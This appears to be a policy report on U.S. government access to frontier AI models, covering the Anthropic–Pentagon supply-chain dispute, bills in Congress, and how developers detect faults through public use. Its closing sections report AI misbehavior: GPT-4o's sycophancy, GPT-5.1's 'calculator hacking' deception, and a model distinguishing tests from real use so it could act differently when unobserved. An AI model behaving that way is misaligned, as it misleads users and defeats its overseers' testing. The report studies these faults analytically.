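The American order is gentler on paper because Section 3 can't compel a developer, as the EU can. But a developer in Europe knows which power officials are using and can ask the EU's courts to review a fine. The EU's purpose is also narrower, since the AI Office asks for a model in order to evaluate it, while the American order leaves room for agencies to use the model in their own work.

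The European approach also has weaknesses. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. The NSA probably also knows far more about hacking than the AI Office does. The American system may therefore produce better and earlier tests, but publishing their legal basis, purpose and deadlines would not make them worse.

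### Remedies and the bills in Congress

Critics mostly want to regulate government review rather than end it. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons in writing. Developers could appeal to a different authority. The government would report each year how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She notes that the administration has reportedly moved in the other direction, telling CAISI shortly after the June order to stop publishing its assessments of models.

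Under such rules, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Fable 5, but it would have had to tell Anthropic what evidence it relied on. Anthropic could then have challenged that evidence before another body. But an appeal takes time, and a government that discovers a real danger may have only hours to act. The Center for American Progress therefore suggests that Congress might give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This seems better for emergencies because it allows fast action but makes officials justify it soon afterward.

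*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test | Distinctive feature | Support in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan; no formal Republican partner |
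| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before any release of an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal use as well as before release | Two Democrats and one Republican |

A fourth proposal, Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

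These bills address some of the objections but could make others worse. All four would give the review a basis in statute. But Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, so it would satisfy critics who object to the lack of a statute but not those who object to licensing itself. Warner's bill would make the rules clearer but leave the NSA in charge, which Trahan objects to. The other three would put a civilian department in charge, but it is the same department that issued the June directive. None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe sets criteria for choosing trusted partners, so even a new law might not resolve the worry about favoritism.

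Progress in Congress has been slow. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should improve the bills' chances, but Trump could still veto them. Even the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Trump signed the bill in January 2027.

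## The view that developers should set conditions on military use

A developer can sell to the military and still refuse to let its model do certain jobs, as Anthropic does. When it won its Pentagon contract in July 2025, Anthropic listed "strict usage policies" among the things that made Claude suitable for sensitive national security work. Less than eight months later, after a dispute over two of those policies, the Pentagon formally labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

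The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to use a military tool, within the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic's objections were narrower than the word "veto" suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. The policy had always prohibited mass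 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two.

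Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's concerns about military use in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

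On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon worsened after one of the company's executives questioned how a contractor had used Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

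Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

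Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude even in its payroll office. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

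### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit appeals court to hear challenges under the newer one, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Its judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military procurement "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

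| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
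| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from defense work |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond. Her main evidence was the government's own paperwork. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could no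 longer trust the company. Government lawyers did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings and admitted that no statute authorized it.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk whether or not the company had a back door into Claude, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's intentions did not matter, because the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had later made its case to Hegseth and lost.

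Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her reading seems better. A company that announces in advance what its product may not do is behaving very differently from a saboteur, and the Pentagon can protect itself by not buying from it. The evidence on motive is more mixed than either court acknowledged. Michael's email of March 4 suggests that the Pentagon would have kept Claude if Anthropic had accepted its wording, which supports the majority's view that the contract term mattered most. But the email is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, and the public insults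 and the boycott went far beyond what a failed negotiation required.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own records point to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

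Even a complete victory in court would not give Anthropic what it wanted in the negotiations. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The courts are deciding how severely the government may punish a supplier for insisting on conditions, not whether the government must accept those conditions.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It had moved toward the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording earlier that month. A company can permit every lawful use in its contract and still train its model to refuse some requests. The new agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, quoted in Lin's order. His judgment should be discounted somewhat because he was writing about a rival on the day he lost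 the customer, but he raised a real problem, since a safety layer limits the Pentagon only if it can stop something the Pentagon wants to do and considers lawful.

The Pentagon's policy is the best guide to Google's and xAI's terms. Hegseth's January order covers any contract for AI services, so the two companies' new agreements should contain the same language. He also told Amodei that other vendors had not raised Anthropic's concerns. The Pentagon used similar language for its May agreements on classified networks.

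| Developer | Position on military use |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most military uses allowed, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that support "all lawful uses" |
| Google and xAI | Covered by the Pentagon's "any lawful use" requirement for AI contracts |

A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired senior officers and 149 former judges also filed in support of Anthropic. AFPI says it filed the only brief on the government's side.

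Developers disagree about when the government should get a model. OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's language on use, opposed government control of access as a "long-term default" and described the restricted GPT-5.6 preview as a step toward wider availability within weeks, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Anthropic resisted the government on military use but was more accommodating about early access. It briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company had the model, and in June, under pressure from export controls, it promised the government early access for testing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has argued that agencies should see a dangerous model only when the public does. OpenAI mainly wants to choose its own customers, while Anthropic has fought hardest over how the military may use its models.

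### How to enforce a limit on a network the developer can't see

A developer ordinarily runs its model on computers it controls or rents, so it can watch for forbidden uses and cut off a customer. It loses most of that control when the model runs on a classified network. The details below come mainly from what Anthropic told the California court about Claude Gov, its model for national security users.

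| Means | On the commercial service | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The developer can look for breaches and close the account | The terms still apply, but the developer can't see a breach |
| Refusals trained into the model | The model declines some requests | The same, until the customer replaces the model |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes | Software scores each prompt for risk, but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores |
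| Staff with security clearances | Seldom needed | They see the work they help with, but must keep it secret |
| Control of new versions | The developer can change or withdraw a model | The installed model keeps running, and the developer can only withhold the next one |

Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sort through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone told the company. The contract still had some force because the firms that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had also agreed to the policy. Employees at such a firm may see how customers use the model, and they would have had a legal reason to object. But the firm would have had to be willing to confront its biggest customer.

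Refusals are trained into the model, so they work without anyone monitoring its use, but they are crude. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners later arranged suitable access. A model on a sealed network also has little information about what a task is for. A request to find patterns in a list of phone calls looks much the same whether the callers are foreign soldiers or American protesters.

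The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes refusals legally risky. Katsas treated the danger that Anthropic might train Claude to withhold authorized functions as justification for excluding it. If the ruling stands, a developer that builds a limit into a military model without the Pentagon's agreement can expect the department to call the limit manipulation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

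Employees with clearances can learn things about the projects they join that a company can't learn from the contract or the model. They can ask questions, refuse to help, or complain through official channels. But they can't describe a secret program to colleagues who lack clearance, and the Pentagon can ask for different staff. So having staff inside an agency, as Anthropic reportedly had at the NSA, gives a company some knowledge but not much control.

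A developer's greatest leverage probably comes from its control over the next version. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off an installed Claude model, and the Pentagon tests each replacement before using it. But models go out of date quickly, and the D.C. Circuit majority noted that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". A customer can fall behind within months if the developer stops delivering new versions. This leverage works only if no rival will supply an equally good model.

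Monitoring would be more useful if someone other than the developer read the results. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so an inspector general or a congressional committee with cleared staff could examine them for signs of domestic surveillance. This would also answer the Pentagon's main complaint, because officials accountable to the public, rather than a company, would be checking the military.

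### Who should decide what is off limits?

The best argument for the Pentagon rests on democratic control, since voters can replace a president and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A company can also change its conditions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes a government lawyer who saw a "very real prospect of new red lines". A commander who plans an operation around a model has good reason to want the rules for its use settled in advance.

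Michael also gave the example of a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits, but the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. If his account is accurate, this was a bad proposal, because an officer facing incoming missiles should not need a company executive's permission. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions, and a fixed ban would not require the Pentagon to call the company.

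Anthropic's strongest case is against autonomous weapons, because its objection is partly a warning about the reliability of its own product. Its engineers have tested Claude extensively and think it makes too many errors to control such weapons. At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but it is at least as good a reason not to let any similar model decide whom to kill. The reliability objection should no longer apply once the model is reliable enough, which the Pentagon can judge by running its own tests.

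The case for the surveillance limit depends more on whether existing law is adequate, and Anthropic has a serious point there. American police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar location data from commercial brokers without one. When people had to read such records, the time this took protected most of the population. An agency could now use AI to combine purchased locations, public posts and property records into a file on nearly everyone, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent this if each step were legal.

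Law on autonomous weapons also leaves much to officials. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a person's approval for every strike. The directive is department policy, so the department's leaders can rewrite it. If they loosened it, an "all lawful uses" clause would allow more without any change to the contract. The department's lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether a secret use is lawful, and courts may never hear of it.

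These gaps in the law are a good reason for Congress to pass a statute, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. That does not mean a supplier can fill them. Anthropic could not see or stop violations, and its limits applied only to its own model. If one developer refuses and three agree, the government loses a supplier but keeps the capability. All the leading developers could insist on the same terms, but Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he would have tried to compel them. A company is still entitled to refuse work it considers dangerous, as Anthropic did, and its refusal made the gaps harder for Congress to ignore.

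### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent reported that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10 and that Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's systems, including Maven, had moved months earlier. Michael said users there preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both".

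Those comparisons came after the decision, so they did not cause it. Hegseth had praised Claude in February, and apart from the argument over restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers on Claude's performance. Anthropic was the first developer to put a frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it lost its place because of the conditions it set rather than any weakness in its model.

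The Pentagon was willing to give up a model it admired, and spend half a year replacing it, rather than accept two limits on its use. National security agencies may therefore not always get the strongest model first, since they may refuse the terms that come with it. But officials were not consistent about this, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos by April. A developer's power to set conditions seems to last about as long as its lead over other developers. Rivals' models could replace Claude in February, but no other company offered anything like Mythos in April.

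## What developers learn from public use and lose without it

When the public uses a model, the developer learns what the model gets wrong, who tries to abuse it and which safeguards fail. A developer that supplies a model only to government agencies may lose knowledge it needs to make the model safe. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude on classified networks, so it could not enforce its limits there or learn much from that use.

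How much a developer loses depends first on what the public can use. It loses little with a government edition of a public model, because public use of the underlying model still reveals most faults. It loses much more when the public doesn't have the model at all, or when the developer has blocked the relevant capability for everyone except government agencies.

### How faults reach the developer

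Ordinary use gives developers their broadest feedback on a deployed model, because people bring it tasks, languages and file formats that no tester thought of. In 2025 OpenAI was surprised by how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Pentagon staff also send a great many requests, but mostly for help with paperwork.

Developers learn from attempted misuse what criminals and foreign spies want from a model and how they try to get it. RUSI cites a case from late 2025, reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. If only cleared officials can use a model, such groups can't attack anyone with it, which is a large part of the reason for restricting it. But if the developer later releases the model, or someone steals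 the weights, the developer will have no record of these groups' methods.

Outsiders also look for jailbreaks out of curiosity, for money or to embarrass a rival. Amazon's researchers found one for Fable 5 within two days of its release. The NSA's testers may be more skilled than most of these people, but an analyst who gets around an annoying refusal has little reason to report it.

Developers can also search users' conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to find past chats in which the user's mood got worse, and to work out whether ChatGPT was at fault. Such chats were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In one, a user gave ambiguous instructions for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when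 the user ran the code and reported that the data was gone. In other chats, the users did not seem to notice anything wrong.

A complaint reaches the developer only if a user notices a fault and takes the trouble to report it. Independent researchers can study a public model more systematically, since they can buy access, run experiments and publish the results, but they generally can't see how other people use it. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model.

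Reporters can turn scattered complaints into pressure on a company. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered complaints about Claude's performance nine days before Anthropic published an explanation. Lawsuits can reveal facts that neither side had volunteered, and much of what outsiders know about the monitoring of Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon. But in cases about secret programs, the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret.

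| Channel | Agencies alone | Agencies and vetted partners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and variety of use | Office, intelligence and military work | More industries, but mostly professionals | Almost every kind of user and task |
| Attempts at misuse | Rogue insiders | Rogue insiders and thieves with a partner's password | Criminals, foreign spies, bored teenagers |
| Jailbreaks found by outsiders | Official testers only | Partners' security teams too | Anyone who cares to try |
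| Usage monitoring | Little or none on some classified networks | Depends on each partner's contract | Extensive for consumer chats |
| Complaints | Through officials, within secrecy rules | Direct, often from technical staff | Very many, of uneven quality |
| Independent research | Only by people with clearances | By partners, if their terms allow it | By anyone, though without others' chats |
| Press and courts | Leaks and the occasional lawsuit | Some interviews with partners | Reporters can try the model and users can sue |

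A developer that releases a model only to partners can still learn a good deal about how it performs in their specialty. The companies in Project Glasswing probably taught Anthropic more about how Mythos Preview finds software flaws than the same number of random customers would have. But those companies would be much less likely to notice if it gave bad advice to a grieving teenager.

### How many uses it takes to see a fault

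The value of volume can be calculated. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction *p* of uses, and that each use is independent, meaning that what happens in one doesn't change the odds in another. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* uses in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)^*n* has to fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, that takes about 3/*p* uses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

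A fault that appears once in ten million uses takes about 30 million uses to find. A thousand agency staff making 50 requests a day each would take 600 days to reach that number, while a hundred million public users making five a day each would take less than 90 minutes.

A developer learns nothing from an occurrence that nobody reports. If *d* is the chance that someone notices an occurrence and gets word of it to the developer, the developer needs about 3/(*pd*) uses. Suppose users notice one occurrence in five and report a tenth of those, and half of the reports reach an engineer who can act on them. Then *d* is 1 in 100, and every wait becomes 100 times longer.

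| Users | Requests a day | Wait for the fault to occur | Wait for a report, if *d* is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agency staff | 50,000 | 600 days | 164 years |
| GenAI.mil, on average until May 2026 | About 350,000 | About 12 weeks | About 23 years |
| 200 partners with 100 users each | 1 million | 30 days | 8 years |
| 100 million members of the public | 500 million | Under 90 minutes | 6 days |

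Each wait is the time needed to reach a 95% chance, with *p* set at one in ten million. The GenAI.mil row uses the 57 million prompts that CDO Magazine reported in May. That many prompts would very probably have triggered such a fault several times, but the chance that even one report had reached the developer would be only about 5%. Use has probably grown since then. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a new high in September.

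Closed logs lengthen the wait by lowering *d*. If the developer can run monitoring software over the conversations and the software catches half of all occurrences, *d* rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, and the wait with 1,000 agency staff falls from 164 years to a little over three. Without the software, shortening the wait that much would take 50 times as many staff.

Developers need millions of users only to find rare faults. A small group is enough to expose common ones, provided that somebody recognizes them as faults. If a fault appears once in a thousand uses, the same 1,000 staff will probably run into it within an hour and a half.

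### Where the calculation breaks down

Real uses are neither independent nor alike. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request *i* its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing the bad behavior. The chance of at least one failure is then:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

They found that the risk often comes from a small number of requests that are unusually likely to produce dangerous output. Suppose ten requests in a million each have a one-in-ten chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the rest have none. A developer that tests the model on 1,000 random requests from that million has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

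The kinds of requests an agency's staff make affect which faults they find more than the small number of staff does. For example, a fault might appear in one of every thousand requests in a certain language, and one in ten thousand public requests might be in that language. The fault would then appear in one in ten million public requests, and the public would find it within hours. An agency whose staff never write in the language wouldn't find it, but if its analysts worked in that language all day, they would probably find it within a morning, and the public's larger numbers would add little.

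The effective sample is also smaller than the number of requests, because the same people make many of them. If a fault depends on how someone's computer is set up, 50 requests from that person reveal no more about it than one request would. A thousand staff then provide only 1,000 trials, however long the developer waits, or closer to one trial if the agency has given them all identical computers.

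Attackers don't make requests at random, so the formula fits jailbreaks badly. A safeguard may hold for months until one person posts a method that works and thousands of people use it that same day.

Finally, *p* changes over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Changes to OpenAI's standing instructions for the models may explain some of this. A 600-day wait makes little sense for a model that its developer will have altered several times, and probably replaced, before then.

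### What developers can see of classified use

Anthropic sees almost nothing of how the Pentagon uses its models, not even the prompts. In April 2026, it told the D.C. appeals court that it had no visibility into its models after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

Cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for use, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with answers people wrote. Anthropic doesn't supervise these evaluations but responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, so what it learns depends on what officials decide to pass on.

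Anthropic described uniformly positive customer feedback to the court, but it had an obvious reason to stress praise in a lawsuit, and the same customers had also asked for improvements. Still, no frontier model goes two years without making serious mistakes. If Anthropic really heard of none, either nobody noticed them or nobody was able to report them to the company.

OpenAI describes a more open arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company wrote that its models for classified work would run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved. It expected this to let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respected OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The agreement did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as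 the NSA, which would need a separate one.

If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI should learn considerably more than Anthropic did. But its classifiers are built to detect particular kinds of misuse, so they are unlikely to reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. The announcement does not make clear whether OpenAI's staff may read whole conversations. A cleared researcher who finds a new fault in a secret document would also have to recreate it with harmless material before showing it to the colleagues who train the next model.

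Developers can learn more easily from use on unclassified networks, but they may not see much there either. OpenAI has promised not to train its other models on GenAI.mil data. A company can keep a promise like that and still count errors if its contract lets it see them. In practice, though, the main experiments by Williams and colleagues used consumer chats from people who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the business edition, and the API through which other companies' software calls the models.

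That is a problem for plans that rely on trusted partners to make up for lost public use. Most partners are companies with trade secrets and lawyers. If their contracts keep their chats private, adding more partners increases use much faster than it increases what the developer can see.

### Three faults that testing missed

The best-known case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

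OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on standard tests and that the small number of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the expert testers' concerns, and released the update.

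Fortune (2025) reported that users then posted many examples on social media. By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

This fault was common enough that anyone who chatted with the model for an afternoon had a fair chance of encountering it. Adding a thousand testers who enjoyed being flattered would not have helped. The public found the fault because people posted their conversations side by side and recognized a pattern. In the calculation, *p* was already high, and public release raised *d*.

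Users' feedback had also helped cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so a developer can collect a lot of feedback and still make its model worse.

A case from 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users began complaining in March that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

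- On March 4 Anthropic reduced how long the model reasoned by default, because long delays made the program look frozen. Users preferred the smarter, slower setting, and the company restored it on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
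- On April 16 it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Employees were often running a different version from the one customers had, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from them. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance. The company credited the users who sent in reports or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

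These three faults were in a product rather than in the trained model, and customers who used Claude through the API did not have them. An agency that ran Claude inside its own software would probably not have encountered any of them, so it would have had none to report. The case is therefore limited evidence about dangerous models, but it is good evidence that even a large staff does not represent a developer's customers well.

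Users could see the faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code, but mostly couldn't see one that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking." It appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI was not yet tracking this kind of deception when it released the model. Williams and colleagues later found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses from a successor, GPT-5.4.

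At that rate, the 1,000 agency staff from the earlier example would encounter calculator hacking about 18 times a day. But they would see only the answer, which may well be correct. If users reported one occurrence in 10,000, the developer would wait more than four and a half years for a report. A developer that can read the conversations and the model's reasoning would have enough examples to study after one day. For this fault, then, access to logs matters far more than public use.

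The same researchers know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT's traffic from the GPT-5 series up to March 2026. If their methods would have caught others, releasing several models to a very large number of people revealed one new kind. Developers may mostly learn from public use how often, and in what circumstances, known faults occur, rather than discover new kinds of fault.

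Agencies complain about getting models later than the public, but the delay lets everyone else test the models first. The longest-lived of the faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code lasted 34 days. An agency that installs a model eight weeks after the public, as the Pentagon did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have had warning of each fault before it began using the model. In a government-first deployment, agencies lose that warning and their own staff have to discover the faults.

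### What agencies add

Agencies also teach developers things that the public can't. Only government customers could have asked for most of the improvements that Anthropic made for Claude Gov in response to their feedback. For example, members of the public can't tell the company that Claude misunderstands a type of intelligence report they have never seen.

Experts are also more likely to notice a mistake. Suppose an analyst notices and reports half of the faults in her field, while an ordinary user reports one in a thousand. Each of her requests would then lead to as many fault reports, on average, as 500 ordinary ones. At 50 requests a day, 1,000 such analysts would find faults as quickly as five million members of the public making five requests each. That is a twentieth of the 100 million in the earlier example, but the gap is much smaller than the difference in headcount, and the analysts'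 reports would probably be better.

High stakes also help in principle, because an analyst about to brief a general has more reason to check an answer than someone asking a casual question. But secrecy makes it hard for the analyst to tell the developer what they found. Without it, feedback can work well, as it did when Anthropic learned of the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and addressed them.

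### The price of learning from the public

Public use exposes faults by letting them happen to people, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how many times. By the time a developer has a 95% chance of receiving a report, the expected number of occurrences is *np*, which equals 3/*d*. If *d* is 1 in 100, that is 300 occurrences. The number of users doesn't change this figure, only how long it takes to reach it. A hundred million people reach it in six days, while 1,000 officials take 164 years.

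In practice, the agency would retire the model long before then, so restricting it prevents most of the harm. But the developer may carry the fault into its next model without knowing about it. In public use, the fault also continues to harm people after the first report, until it is fixed. At 50 occurrences a day, a fix that takes four days allows another 200 occurrences.

Whether learning about a fault through public use justifies the harm depends on the fault. It is tolerable for three hundred people to get bad answers about an earthquake if the developer learns to correct them. Giving even one person working instructions for a biological weapon is not tolerable, whatever the developer learns. The argument for releasing a model to find out what is wrong with it therefore fails for the gravest dangers, because the release could cause the very harm the developer hopes to learn how to prevent.

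Developers can also discover unexpected failures without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, before any customer had the model, limited and closely monitored use by the company's own staff exposed failures that its tests had missed.

Both agencies and the public might miss some dangers, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects that someone is watching. Williams and colleagues showed that such detection is possible by having GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each set of conventional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference could pass every test and then act differently with customers.

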